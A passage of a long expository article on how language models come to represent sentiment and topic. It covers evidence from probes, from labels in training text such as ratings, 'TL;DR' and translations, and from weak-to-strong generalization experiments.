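| oven water soil | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

"Water" doesn't change the expected share of cooking because both topics use the word equally often. The last column is always 0.1 plus half that share, so a model that predicts well has to track it. Tracking it improves prediction in the same way that tracking sentiment does.

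In the last row, "oven" and "soil" cancel out in the prediction of the next word. Unlike "great" and "terrible" in the earlier example, they still affect later predictions, because together they make a mixed document more likely. If "oven" came next, its probability would rise from 0.35 to only 0.44, whereas the first "oven" raised it to 0.47. A model therefore needs more than one number, even with two topics.

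Word order makes no difference in this model. "Soil water oven" gives the same estimates as "oven water soil", and no word can reverse the meaning of the next one.

*Deep de Finetti* (2023) fits LDA to a collection of documents to estimate each document's topic mixture, then trains a linear probe to predict that mixture from a language model's activations. The true mixture is known for synthetic text but not for real text, so on real text the probe measures only how well the activations predict LDA's estimates. The probe worked best on the last token's activations for some datasets and on the average over all tokens for others.

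### Where does a transformer store topic?

*How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure* (Li, Li and Risteski, 2023) answers this question mathematically for a very simple case. Each document draws on a few of many topics, and every word belongs to exactly one topic. The transformer has a single layer and learns to fill in hidden words, as BERT does.

Three parts of this transformer could store topic, and Li and colleagues prove a result for each:

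- The embeddings are the fixed vectors for the words in the vocabulary. If only these can change, the loss is lowest when two words from the same topic have, on average, a larger dot product than two words from different topics. A document full of "toad" and "lizard" then gives "frog" a high score.
- The value matrix determines what each visible word contributes to the prediction. If the embeddings contain no information about topic and the model attends equally to every word, the best value matrix makes each visible word raise the scores of words from its own topic relative to the rest. Adding up these contributions amounts to counting the words from each topic.
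- The attention weights determine how much each visible word counts. With the value matrix fixed at its best setting, the best attention weights favour words from the same topic. The minimum size of this preference grows with the number of topics in a document.

In the experiments, training only the embeddings or only the value matrix gave a loss just slightly higher than training everything. So even a one-layer network doesn't have to store topic in one particular part, and finding it in one part doesn't show that the others lack it, just as finding the sentiment unit doesn't show that the rest of the model lacks information about sentiment.

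The network also learns to count topic words before it learns which words to attend to. In the first 400 training steps, the value matrix grew while attention stayed nearly uniform, and the attention weights became concentrated on particular words only later. This is because attention depends on the product of two matrices that both start close to zero. How fast each can change depends on the size of the other, so both change slowly at first.

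To test this on real text, Li and colleagues fitted LDA with 100 topics to a sample of Wikipedia and kept only the most characteristic words of each topic. They then compared pairs of words from the same topic with pairs from different topics in five pretrained models. A ratio of 1 means no difference:

| Model | Similarity of embeddings, same topic ÷ different topics | Attention, same topic ÷ different topics |
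|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.21 | 1.32 |
| ALBERT | 5.64 | 1.33 |
| BART | 2.80 | 1.35 |
| ELECTRA | 5.98 | 2.14 |
| RoBERTa | 6.44 | 1.40 |
| BERT with random weights | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In all five models, words from the same topic are more similar than unrelated words, and the row for random weights shows that this comes from training. The ratios can exaggerate the differences between models, because they also depend on how similar unrelated words are in each model. If unrelated words have a similarity of 0.5 in one model and 0.02 in another, and a shared topic adds 0.1 in both, the ratios are 1.2 and 6.

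These results are far from showing that a current language model represents what a document is about. None of the five models is an ordinary next-token predictor, and the proofs assume that topics share no words. More importantly, the table describes relations between words. It shows that "Mozart" is closer to "Schubert" than to "algebra", but not that the activations partway through an article identify its subject as music. Li and colleagues state that they use "semantic structure" to mean which words occur together. The results are therefore compatible with the view that language models only learn word associations.

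### Is topic easier to decode than sentiment?

Topic should be easier to infer from a text than sentiment. Most of the content words in an article on gardening relate to gardening, and the subject usually stays the same from one paragraph to the next. Fewer of the words in a review express an opinion. Some of those are negated, and the reviewer may praise a pan's handle and then complain about its lid.

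An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a text is equally likely to be about either of two topics, and that 40% of its words each add 0.5 to the log-odds of the correct one. After ten words the total is 2, a probability of 0.88. For sentiment, suppose that only 5% of words carry evidence, that each shifts the log-odds by 1.5, and that 30% of them point the wrong way because of negation or a passing compliment. After ten words the expected total is only 0.3, a probability of 0.57. After a hundred words the totals are 20 and 3, so topic is practically certain and sentiment has a probability of 0.95. The gap should be widest in short texts. It should be narrower for a model that understands phrases like "not terrible", since fewer words would mislead it.

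Some of the earlier results fit this account. A single added "Wonderful" could mislead a classifier about sentiment, but one stray word should rarely change a document's apparent topic. The 2017 network's emphasis on the last few sentences of a long review should also matter less for identifying its topic, because those sentences are usually about the same thing as the rest. A result in *Deep de Finetti* fits the account less well. If topic showed evenly throughout a document, averaging over all the tokens should be the safest choice, but for some datasets the last token worked better.

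Radford and colleagues also report scores that allow a rough comparison on single sentences. Besides testing sentiment on MR, the set of film-review sentences, they used a dataset called SUBJ to test whether a classifier could tell subjective sentences from objective ones. Subjectivity, like topic, can affect the choice of words throughout a sentence, though it isn't itself a topic.

| Input to the classifier | SUBJ (subjective or objective) | MR (favourable or unfavourable) |
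|---|---|---|
| Words and short word sequences | 93.2% | 79.4% |
| Skip-thought vectors, trained on books | 93.7% | 79.5% |
| LSTM trained on Amazon reviews | 94.6% | 86.9% |

Models that used only word sequences scored nearly 14 points lower on sentiment than on subjectivity. Training a network on books barely changed either score. Training one on reviews raised the sentiment score by 7.5 points and the subjectivity score by only 1.4, which nearly halved the gap.

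When many words reveal a property, as with subjectivity and probably topic, word counts alone can predict it nearly as well as a network could. A high probe score is then weaker evidence that the network has learned the property.

The comparison is only rough because the two datasets contain different sentences, and the film-review sentences may be harder to classify. A fair test would use the same texts for both properties, such as Amazon reviews, which each have a star rating and a product category. A researcher could fit the same probe to the same layer with ten labels for each property, then repeat the test with word counts instead to see how much of each score comes from the language model.

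## Does a label that appears more often in web text become a more salient concept?

Much of the text on the web contains traces of its topic and sentiment, which may be why language models represent both. Testing this explanation requires comparing frequent labels with rare ones, or training models with and without a label. Researchers have done this with facts, translations and artificial grammars, though none of these experiments measures sentiment. Frequency seems to help with facts and translations, and the work on grammars suggests that a label's position matters too.

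### Labels printed beside text

Star ratings are one label that writers and websites attach to text. Another is "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), which writers put before a summary of their own post.

| Printed label | What it marks | Usual position |
|---|---|---|
| Star rating | The writer's opinion | Above or below the review, depending on the site |
| "TL;DR" | A summary | Between the long text and the summary |
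| Language name, such as "French:" | The language of the next words | Before the translation |
| Hashtag | The subject of a post, or the writer's attitude | Inside the post or at its end |
| Web address | The source, and often the topic | Outside the text |

A label can be common on the web and still be rare in training text. Every web page has an address, but developers usually train on the page's text alone. Similarly, all 82 million reviews in the 2017 corpus had star ratings, but the training text probably didn't include them.

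Some web addresses also appear far more often than others. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) counted the documents from each address in DCLM, a filtered collection of web pages. The most common 0.2% of addresses, each with more than about 1,000 documents, covered 41.6% of the data, and the most common 2% covered 65.1%.

The most careful count is of translations. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) examined the 780 billion tokens that Google used to train PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model. They used software to identify the language of each token, then looked for pairs of sentences with nearly the same meaning in English and one of 44 other languages. About 1.4% of the pieces of text were bilingual, and 0.34% contained at least one translated sentence. They found over 30 million translated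 pairs, though nobody had put them there to teach translation.

Few of these translations had a printed label. Most appeared in separate paragraphs with no regular pattern. Briakou and colleagues searched for common prefixes that end in a colon and found 1,464 pairs introduced by a language name in English, such as "French:", and about 2,850 with one of three similar kinds of prefix. The search missed rarer prefixes and other formats, so the true number of labelled translations is higher, but they still seem to be far less common than unlabelled ones.

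Bilingual text is also a poor indicator of translation. In a sample of 100 English-French pieces, only 20 contained translations in the usual sense. Another 20 had related content, such as a paraphrase, and 55 had no translation. Many of these only cited a foreign name or title, or came from a page with unrelated text in both languages. The remaining five were software errors.

### GPT-2 and "TL;DR"

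OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) and described it as trained "simply to predict the next word in 40GB of Internet text". Radford, Wu and colleagues suggest in the accompanying paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, that ordinary web text contains demonstrations of tasks. In one of their examples, a speaker dislikes the word "perfume" and prefers the French "parfum", which is easier to predict for a model that can translate.

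They argue that a model that predicts the whole text as well as possible must also translate as well as possible. The loss in supervised translation training would cover only the translated words, given the original. A language model's loss includes those same terms, plus the loss on every other word. In practice, training may not get close to the best possible predictions. In preliminary experiments with a simplified version of the problem, large enough models did learn several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with explicit supervision.

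Radford and colleagues used "TL;DR:" to test whether a printed label could elicit a task from GPT-2. They added it to the end of news articles, had the model generate 100 tokens, and kept the first three sentences as a summary. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures overlap in wording with a reference summary:

| Method | Average ROUGE score |
|---|---|
| Best supervised system | 32.75 |
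| First three sentences of the article | 31.55 |
| GPT-2 with "TL;DR:" | 21.40 |
| Three random sentences from the article | 20.98 |
| GPT-2 without "TL;DR:" | 15.03 |

The label clearly changed what GPT-2 wrote, raising its score by 6.4 points. But the summaries scored hardly better than three random sentences from the article, and slightly worse on one of the three component scores, which counts matching pairs of words (8.27 against 8.63). Without the label, GPT-2 would presumably continue the article, and a continuation overlaps less with a summary than the article's own sentences do. GPT-2 may therefore have learned to return to what the article said when given the label, without learning to pick out the main points. Radford and colleagues observed that the summaries often focused on the end of the article or confused details such as the number of cars in a crash.

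They also didn't report how often "TL;DR:" occurs in the training text, or compare it with a rarer phrase of similar meaning. The experiment therefore shows that a printed label can elicit behaviour, but not that the label's frequency makes it effective.

GPT-2's translations were weak too. Its developers had tried to remove non-English pages, and a language detector found only 10 megabytes of French in the 40 gigabytes of text. Given a few example translations, the model scored 11.5 BLEU from French to English but only 5 from English to French, slightly worse than replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent.

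### A rating before the review or after it

Whether a website puts star ratings before or after its reviews could affect why a language model learns sentiment, even if the number of ratings stays the same.

In the earlier example, positive reviews were five times as common as negative ones, and the words "This product is" were followed by "great", "terrible" or another word. Suppose that the whole review consists of this one slot and a rating, which is either "good" or "bad". These are the lowest average losses that a model can achieve, in bits:

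| | Rating after the word | Rating before the word | No rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the word | 1.43 | 1.19 | 1.43 |
| Loss on the rating | 0.41 | 0.65 | – |
| Total | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.43 |

The first two totals are equal because

p(word) × p(rating | word) = p(rating) × p(word | rating).

The order changes what the model has to work out, but not how much there is to predict. When the rating comes last, a model that ignores the wording has a loss of 0.65 bits on the rating, compared with 0.41 for a model that uses it, so training rewards inferring the reviewer's opinion from the wording. When the rating comes first, the model can reduce its loss on the word by the same 0.24 bits without inferring anything, because an attention head can copy the rating forward.

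The difference grows in a longer review. If several slots are related to one another only through the reviewer's opinion, a model that already has the rating gains nothing from keeping a running total of favourable and unfavourable words. In real reviews the total can still help, because a three-star rating doesn't settle whether the next sentence will praise the handle or complain about the lid. Without a rating, as in the 2017 experiment, the running total is useful only for predicting later words.

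### Models trained with labels in front

A model trained with labels in front of its text should learn to use those labels, but it may become worse at inferring them. *CTRL* provides evidence that models learn to use the labels. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a transformer with 1.63 billion parameters on text from Amazon, Wikipedia, Reddit and other sources, adding labels that already came with the text. A user could start a review with "Rating: 5.0" or "Rating: 1.0". In the printed samples, the first led to praise for a hair product and the second to complaints about a flimsy case.

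Keskar and colleagues also put web addresses at the start of documents. They invented a CNN address about a US president meeting a British prime minister and changed only the year. The model wrote about Bush and Blair for 2007, Obama and Cameron for 2014, and Trump and May for 2018. These samples show that the model used the labels, but Keskar and colleagues didn't measure how often a rating produced the right sentiment. In both rating samples, the model wrote a second review with the same rating as the first, which it could have just copied.

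A user can still infer a text's label with such a model by applying Bayes' rule to the text's probability under each label. Keskar and colleagues used this method to rank the likely sources of a sentence. But the method runs the model separately for each label, so it doesn't require the model to represent the inferred label while processing the text. The rankings were also unstable. Removing the full stop from "Global warming is a lie." changed the top source from a forum for unpopular opinions to one for simple explanations.

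Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, tested whether putting labels in front of training text makes a model worse at inferring them. They generated sentences from artificial grammars. Each sentence starts as a single symbol, and in each of five stages, rules replace every symbol with two or three others. Each stage uses one of two sets of rules, so there are 32 possible grammars. The choice of rules is a hidden property of the sentence, like the opinion behind a review.

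They trained transformers with labels that revealed none, one, three or all five of the choices. The labels came before the sentence, and the models never had to predict them. In the models trained with labels, half of the training sentences had blank tokens in place of the labels. Higuchi and colleagues then gave each model the start of a new sentence, without labels, and measured how often it completed the sentence grammatically:

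| Choices revealed in training | First 5 symbols given | First 10 | First 25 | First 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

After only five symbols, the models trained with three or five labels almost always failed. Linear probes on their activations identified the rules at about chance level, while probes on the model trained without labels did better. The gap in probe accuracy largely disappeared after 50 or 100 symbols, and the models trained with one or three labels became slightly better at completing sentences than the one trained without any.

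All the models had about the same average loss on sentences without labels. The first five symbols contribute little to this average because each sentence has between 32 and 243. A concept can therefore become much harder to read from short texts without visibly changing the average loss.

The experiment supports half of the argument about position. Putting labels first made the hidden property harder to infer from a short text, even though half of the training sentences had no labels to copy. Higuchi and colleagues didn't test whether putting the same labels after the sentences makes the property easier to infer. Khalifa and colleagues, whom Gao and colleagues cite, put document identifiers after the text so that a model could attribute information to its source.

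Gao and colleagues used web addresses as labels for real web text. For the first 90% of training, they put each document's address before it and computed the loss only on the document. For the last 10%, they left the addresses out. A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning. A model trained without the addresses scored 55.7% with the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%.

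The final training phase without addresses was essential. A model trained with addresses throughout scored 50.3% when tested without them, 5.4 points below the ordinary model, apparently because it had come to depend on a label that was always present in training.

Gao and colleagues also varied the labels. Replacing each address with a random string gave the same score of 56.7%, so the names didn't need to mean anything as long as they grouped documents from the same source. Short topic descriptions written by another model did about as well, at 56.6%. When they kept only the most common 0.2% of addresses and marked the rest "unknown", the score was 56.4%. They conclude that rare addresses help too, but the difference is only 0.3 points and each figure comes from a single training run. They argue that the variation between runs should be low.

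These scores don't show whether the source or topic of a document became more salient. A model could do better on general tests because it learned more from good sources, which is one explanation Gao and colleagues suggest. That doesn't require a representation of source or topic that a probe could find more easily.

### How often does a fact need to appear?

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. For each relation, they counted how often its pairs, such as "France" and "Paris", appeared in the same stretch of training text. For two OLMo models, with one and seven billion parameters, they searched about two trillion tokens of training data for some 10,000 names and terms. For GPT-J, which has six billion parameters, they used approximate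 counts.

They then tested whether a model represents each relation linearly. If s is the activation vector at "France" in a middle layer and o is the vector from which the model predicts "Paris", the relation is linear to the extent that

o ≈ W s + b

holds with the same matrix W and vector b for every country. They estimated W and b from eight examples. To check whether the approximation captured something the model used, they edited s to make the model give another country's capital, and measured how often this worked. This success rate, which they call causality, is a stronger test than decodability.

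In the OLMo models, causality had a correlation of 0.82 with the average number of times a relation's pairs appeared together. Its correlations with how often the first and second terms appeared at all were lower, at 0.66 and 0.59. This fits the idea that a label has to appear beside the thing it labels.

Average causality exceeded 0.9 once pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times in the larger OLMo model, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo model. Merullo and colleagues tested the OLMo models at eight points in training, from 41 billion to two trillion tokens. Relations that passed the threshold early in training were also linear early, so the result doesn't just reflect how much training the model had received.

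Low frequency didn't always prevent a model from knowing a fact. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average, yet the larger OLMo model named the right constellation 84% of the time when given five examples. Causality, which measures how well a single linear map could change the answer, was only 44%. The relation was therefore much more salient when measured by accuracy after a few examples than when measured by causality.

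Merullo and colleagues also estimated frequency from the quality of the linear representation. For relations left out of the fitting, their estimate of how often the second term appeared was within a factor of ten of the true count about 70% of the time. But the estimates could depend heavily on the example. The method estimated that Princess Diana's name appeared 5,826 times in GPT-J's training text when the example was Prince William, and 131 times when it was Prince Harry. The true figure was 27,094. Their estimates of how often pairs appeared together were much less accurate, only slightly better than always guessing the average.

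This is good evidence that frequency correlates with linear structure, but factual relations differ from sentiment. A factual relation links two names, so counting how often "France" appears near "Paris" gives a reasonable estimate of how often text expresses that relation. A reviewer's opinion has no such pair of strings to count. Merullo and colleagues left out relations that aren't factual for a similar reason. Models associate pilots with men, for instance, but "pilot" doesn't lead to the word "man" the way "France" leads to "Paris".

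### Removing translations from the training text

Merullo and colleagues compared relations as they found them. Briakou and colleagues intervened, training smaller versions of PaLM with and without the translations they had found. The full training set had 51.2 million examples of 2,048 tokens each, of which about 0.5% contained translations. In a second version, they replaced those examples with other bilingual text, so that the total amount of text stayed the same. These are the BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English:

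| Model and prompt | Full training text | Translations removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, no examples | 12.5 | 5.1 |
| 1 billion parameters, five examples | 14.8 | 8.9 |
| 8 billion parameters, no examples | 24.0 | 22.2 |
| 8 billion parameters, five examples | 30.4 | 27.4 |

Removing the translations, a very small part of the training text, cut the smaller model's score without examples by more than half. Removing the remaining bilingual text as well lowered the score by only another 1.2 points. So the translations mattered much more than the other bilingual text.

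How much the translations seemed to matter also depended on how the researchers prompted the model. When the smaller model translated from English into the same four languages without examples, removing the translations from its training data made almost no difference (15.7 before and 16.4 after on chrF, a score based on matching characters). With five examples in the prompt, removing the translations lowered the score from 30.9 to 18.7. The model trained with the translations had evidently learned something about translation that the prompt without examples didn't bring out.

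Some of the ability to translate must come from other sources. The larger model still scored 17.3 BLEU when translating into English without examples, even after Briakou and colleagues had removed all the text they could identify as non-English from its training data. The software will have missed some foreign text, and the model could translate only from languages written in the Latin alphabet, where many words resemble English ones.

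Briakou and colleagues also found that the most common printed label wasn't the most effective one. They had the full PaLM model translate out of English, introducing each translation either with the language's English name ("French:") or with its own name for itself ("Français:"). The counts show how often each kind of label occurred with the translations they had found:

| Amount of text in the language | English name: count | English name: chrF | Native name: count | Native name: chrF |
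|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,207 | 52.8 | 781 | 60.8 |
| Medium | 219 | 30.6 | 136 | 46.1 |
| Low | 38 | 28.3 | 64 | 42.3 |

For languages with a high or medium amount of text, the native name was a rarer label than the English name but produced much better translations, mainly because PaLM often answered in the wrong language after an English name. Across all languages, it used the right one 69% of the time after an English name and 97% after a native name. A native name is probably a more reliable sign that the next words will be in that language, since English writers also use "French:" to introduce remarks in English. With five examples in the prompt, the two kinds of label worked equally well.

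### Frequency against reliability, bits and variety

The native names suggest that a label's reliability can matter more than its frequency. The hidden-variable account makes the same prediction. If a label appears N times after the text it describes, a model that infers it as well as possible saves

N × [H(label) − H(label | text)]

bits over the whole training set. Here H(label) is the average loss on the label for a model that ignores the text, and H(label | text) is the average loss for one that uses the text perfectly. Frequency affects only N.

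Suppose a label has two equally common values and the text fully determines the property it is meant to mark. If the label is always correct, knowing the property saves a model one bit each time it predicts the label. The saving falls to 0.53 bits if the label is correct 90% of the time, and to 0.12 bits if it is correct 70% of the time. A label that is 70% correct would therefore have to appear more than eight times as often as one that is always correct to save the same total. The saving is also smaller when one value is more common than the other. If five in six ratings are positive, for example, it is at most 0.65 bits.

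The variety of contexts in which a label appears also matters. A thousand ratings of the same kettle might teach a model only that broken lids go with one star, while a thousand ratings of different products favor a more general representation of opinion. Neither the number of labels nor the number of bits saved on the training text distinguishes these cases.

The evidence on frequency holds some of these factors fixed but never all of them:

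| Comparison | Held fixed | Not held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Merullo and colleagues: different relations at one point in training | Model and total training | Kind of fact, bits saved, variety of contexts |
| Merullo and colleagues: one relation at different points in training | Model and kind of fact | Total training |
| Briakou and colleagues: with and without translations | Model size, total text and amount of English text | Other bilingual text, which replaced the translations |
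| Briakou and colleagues: different languages in PaLM | Model | Amount of text in each language, similarity to English |

The experiment that removed translations has the strongest design, because little else in the training text changed. It shows that demonstrations of a task can make a model better at it. But it compares training on most of the translations with training on almost none, so it can't show whether twice as many would help further. Removing the translations also removed all the bits a model could save by predicting them better and all the contexts they appeared in, so the experiment can't separate the effect of frequency from the effects of those two factors.

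Comparing languages is much less informative. Across the 44 languages, the number of text pieces with translations correlated at 0.94 with the number of pieces in each language alone. PaLM might translate French better than Nepali because its training data had more French translations, or because it had more French text overall.

For sentiment, the clearest test would use the same reviews in every training run and vary only the share that end with a rating. Changing some ratings at random would make them less reliable without changing their frequency, and moving them to the start of the review would test whether position matters. Researchers have varied the share of toxic text in a similar way. Raising the share of reviews with ratings should make sentiment easier to learn from a few labelled examples, but mainly when the ratings are accurate and come last.

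Frequency may also matter less in larger models. The threshold in Merullo and colleagues' study was about 4,000 appearances for the model with one billion parameters and 1,000 for the one with seven billion, though they caution against drawing conclusions from three models. Briakou and colleagues removed translations from the training data and tested their models without examples in the prompt. Scores for translating into English fell by 59% in the smaller model, but by only 8% in the model with eight times as many parameters. If this trend continues, a much larger model could learn a concept from a rare label, provided that the label is reliable.

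## How much supervision does it take to draw out a salient concept?

If a model already represents a concept, labels only have to indicate which of the model's concepts to apply, and a few can be enough. Suppose a model could divide a set of reviews in 2,048 equally plausible ways, such as by sentiment, product or length, and each wrong division agrees with the right one on half of the reviews. Each correct label then rules out about half of the remaining wrong divisions. After 11 labels, one wrong division is left on average. After 15, the chance that any is left is at most about one in 16.

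Real models favour some divisions over others. If a model assigns the right division a probability of p before seeing any labels, about log₂(1/p) correct labels are enough to make that division the leading candidate. That is one label if p is a half and 20 if p is one in a million. In this idealised picture, p measures salience. The 2017 network's success with 11 labelled sentences suggests that p for sentiment was at least one in a few thousand.

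If some labels are wrong at random, each label is less informative and the model needs more labels. Systematic errors are worse because they can favor a different rule. For example, if the labeller marks every review containing "not" as negative, that rule is also one of the candidates, and it fits every label, whereas sentiment fits only most of them. More labels then strengthen the evidence for the wrong rule, and the model will apply sentiment only if sentiment was far more salient to begin with.

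### Performance gap recovered

Weak-to-strong experiments test what happens with faulty labels. A small model, the supervisor, learns a task from true labels and then labels new examples. A larger pretrained model, the student, trains on those labels, including the wrong ones. Another copy of the larger model trains on true labels, and its score serves as the ceiling. If the student does better than its supervisor, the result is weak-to-strong generalization. The usual measure is the performance gap recovered:

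PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) had GPT-2 judge whether proposed answers to science questions were correct, then trained a larger model, Qwen-14B, on its judgements. GPT-2 was right 64.7% of the time. Qwen was right 77.9% of the time after training on GPT-2's labels and 93.4% after training on true ones. GPT-2's labels therefore produced 13.2 points of the 28.7-point improvement over GPT-2 that true labels produced, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 46%. PGR is zero if the student only matches its supervisor and negative if it does worse. One method in the same study had a PGR of −11% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

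### When does the student outperform its supervisor?

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this measure in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). Their students and supervisors were pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, some trained with millions of times as much computation as others. They tested the models on text classification, chess puzzles and reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer.

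| Task | PGR with ordinary finetuning |
|---|---|
| Text classification (22 datasets) | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some students close to their supervisors in size |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% |

The 22 datasets include SST and a set of tweets labelled for sentiment. But Burns and colleagues numbered the datasets in their plots instead of naming them, so their results don't show whether sentiment was easier to elicit than the rest.

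"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" raised the PGR for text classification by letting the student disagree with its supervisor. Its "confidence loss" trains the student towards a weighted average of the supervisor's label and the student's own current answer rounded to 0 or 1. Suppose that the supervisor gives a review a 0.3 probability of being positive, the student's answer rounds to 1 (positive), and that answer has a weight of 0.75, the maximum for the largest students. The training target is then 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student is trained towards "positive" despite the supervisor's label. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method rounds the student's answers so that half of each batch counts as positive, which assumes that the two classes are equally common.

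The kind of error in the labels matters as much as the number of errors. Burns and colleagues trained linear probes on a model's activations for science questions. When they flipped labels at random, the probes became much more accurate than their labels. When the labels came from a supervisor probe that used only some of the same activations, the student probe could reproduce its errors exactly and barely improved on it. In a more extreme test, they added the supervisor's answer to every prompt ("I think this is correct. What do you think?"). The student could then imitate its supervisor by copying that answer, and the average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2%. With the confidence loss, it was still only about 5%.

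In Burns and colleagues' main experiments, larger student models copied fewer of their supervisors' errors, even though they had more capacity to do so. A small model's errors are apparently not a salient pattern to a large one. They warn that human errors may be salient, because models learn to predict what people write, including their errors. For a model trained on human labels, what a person would say might therefore be at least as salient as the right answer.

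Lang and colleagues try to use the supervisor's labels only for questions the student can't answer itself. They first train the student to predict whether it can answer a question, using true labels from a separate dataset. If the predicted probability is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the supervisor's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. The method therefore replaces some faulty supervision with accurate supervision from another task. With GPT-2 as the supervisor, it raised the PGR from 46% to 65% on science questions, from 4% to 15% on BoolQ and from 21% to 35% on CosmosQA, a test of commonsense reading. On BoolQ, the student still gained little from a supervisor that is right 65% of the time, although the student's ceiling is 90%.

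### Can further training make a concept more salient?

Burns and colleagues suggest that weak supervision works best when the intended concept is already salient to the student model. If so, making the concept more salient should raise the performance gap recovered (PGR). They propose doing this by finetuning the student on relevant text, using next-token prediction and no labels. They cite the sentiment neuron as evidence that finetuning a language model on reviews makes sentiment salient.

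Radford and colleagues trained their 2017 network on reviews from the start, so they had no earlier version in which sentiment was less salient. Their experiment therefore doesn't quite show that a model needs fewer labels for sentiment once training on reviews has made it more salient. Testing that claim would require comparing how many labels a general language model needs for sentiment before and after finetuning on reviews.

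Burns and colleagues ran their own experiment on chat data. They first finetuned the student to predict the text of the prompts and replies in the reward-modelling dataset, including the replies people had ranked worst, but left out the record of which replies people preferred. Then they trained the student on the weak supervisor's preference labels as before. The extra step raised the PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. The ceiling model also received the extra training, so the increase isn't just due to the student having had more training than the ceiling model. The PGR reached about 30% to 40% when they also stopped training at the point where accuracy on true labels peaked, which requires having those labels.

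However, the text may have revealed something about the preferences. Some of the replies came from people or from stronger models. If raters tended to prefer those replies, the extra training showed the student many examples of good answers. The student could then favour replies that resemble them without having seen any ratings, so a reply's source may have served as an implicit label for its quality. Burns and colleagues note that some information may have leaked this way, and they suggest repeating the test with replies from weaker models only.

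They also measured only the PGR, not whether people's preferences had become easier to read from the activations. The student may have improved because it became more familiar with chat dialogues in general. The experiment is good evidence that predicting relevant text helps a model learn from weak labels, but greater salience is only one possible reason.

### Probes before and after finetuning

Burns and colleagues did use probes on a selection of their text-classification tasks, taking linear decodability as the measure of salience. These are the average accuracies:

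| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on the pretrained model, fitted to true labels | 72% |
| Finetuning on weak labels, then a probe fitted to true labels | 78% |
| Finetuning on true labels | 82% |

The first row is ten points below the last, so the pretrained models didn't represent most of these tasks fully linearly, at least in the final layer, the only one Burns and colleagues probed. Other researchers have found that sentiment is often easier to decode or has stronger effects in the middle layers, so 72% may underestimate the accuracy a probe could reach.

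The second row is more surprising. Finetuning on faulty labels made the correct answers easier to decode and closed 60% of the gap. The finetuned model's own answers were noticeably less accurate than the probe's. Training on a supervisor's mistakes can evidently strengthen the representation of the intended concept while teaching the model to repeat some of those mistakes. But fitting the probe still requires true labels. It would be useful if a small number were enough, which Burns and colleagues didn't test.

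### Had pretraining already shown the tasks?

A task may be easy for a student model because examples of it appeared in the model's pretraining text, a problem Burns and colleagues call "pretraining leakage". They consider it highly likely that GPT-4's training text included questions like the science questions in their tests, and they warn that their results may therefore be too optimistic about abilities that nobody has demonstrated in writing. A model might have such an ability, but it could be harder to elicit.

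This kind of leakage is almost certain for sentiment because the web is full of reviews. So we can't infer from a model's success with a few sentiment labels how many it would need for a concept that is rarely labeled in text.

Burns and colleagues tested one case without leakage, using images. Their students were DINO models, which learn from images alone and never receive a class label such as "dog". The supervisor was AlexNet, an older image classifier. They trained a linear probe on each student's frozen activations, using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 images, and tested it on 10,000 others:

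| Student | Supervisor | Student's probe | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Both students outperformed AlexNet, so a model that has never seen a label can still represent classes well enough for weak labels to elicit them. The second student was more accurate but had a lower PGR because its ceiling was much higher. Since PGR is a share, comparing it across models can be misleading without the underlying scores.

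The result may not carry over to every concept in text. Pictures of dogs look alike in ways that a model can discover without labels, and favourable reviews also have much in common. Other properties may be less apparent from the text itself.

### Sentiment from a prompt

A prompt can replace labels altogether by naming the concept. In the terms used above, an instruction to judge a review's sentiment raises p close to one before the model has received a single example. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested this on eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with no examples in the prompt, with eight correctly labelled ones, and with eight whose labels he had systematically swapped:

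| Task | No examples | Eight correct examples | Eight swapped examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, SST | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% |
| Sentiment, IMDB | 92.4% | 93.7% | 48.4% |
| News topic | 76.0% | 85.6% | 43.9% |
| Whether two questions mean the same | 40.6% | 78.4% | 71.6% |

Eight correct examples improved topic classification by almost ten points but sentiment classification by only one or two, so for sentiment the instruction had already elicited nearly everything that examples could. The larger gain for topic need not mean that the model represents topic less well, because examples may also show how a dataset separates its categories. The scores without examples are slightly inflated for IMDB and news, since Krishna Kumar left out the 12% to 13% of answers that matched no label. The model had also been instruction-tuned (trained to follow instructions), so these figures don't measure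 what pretraining alone provides.

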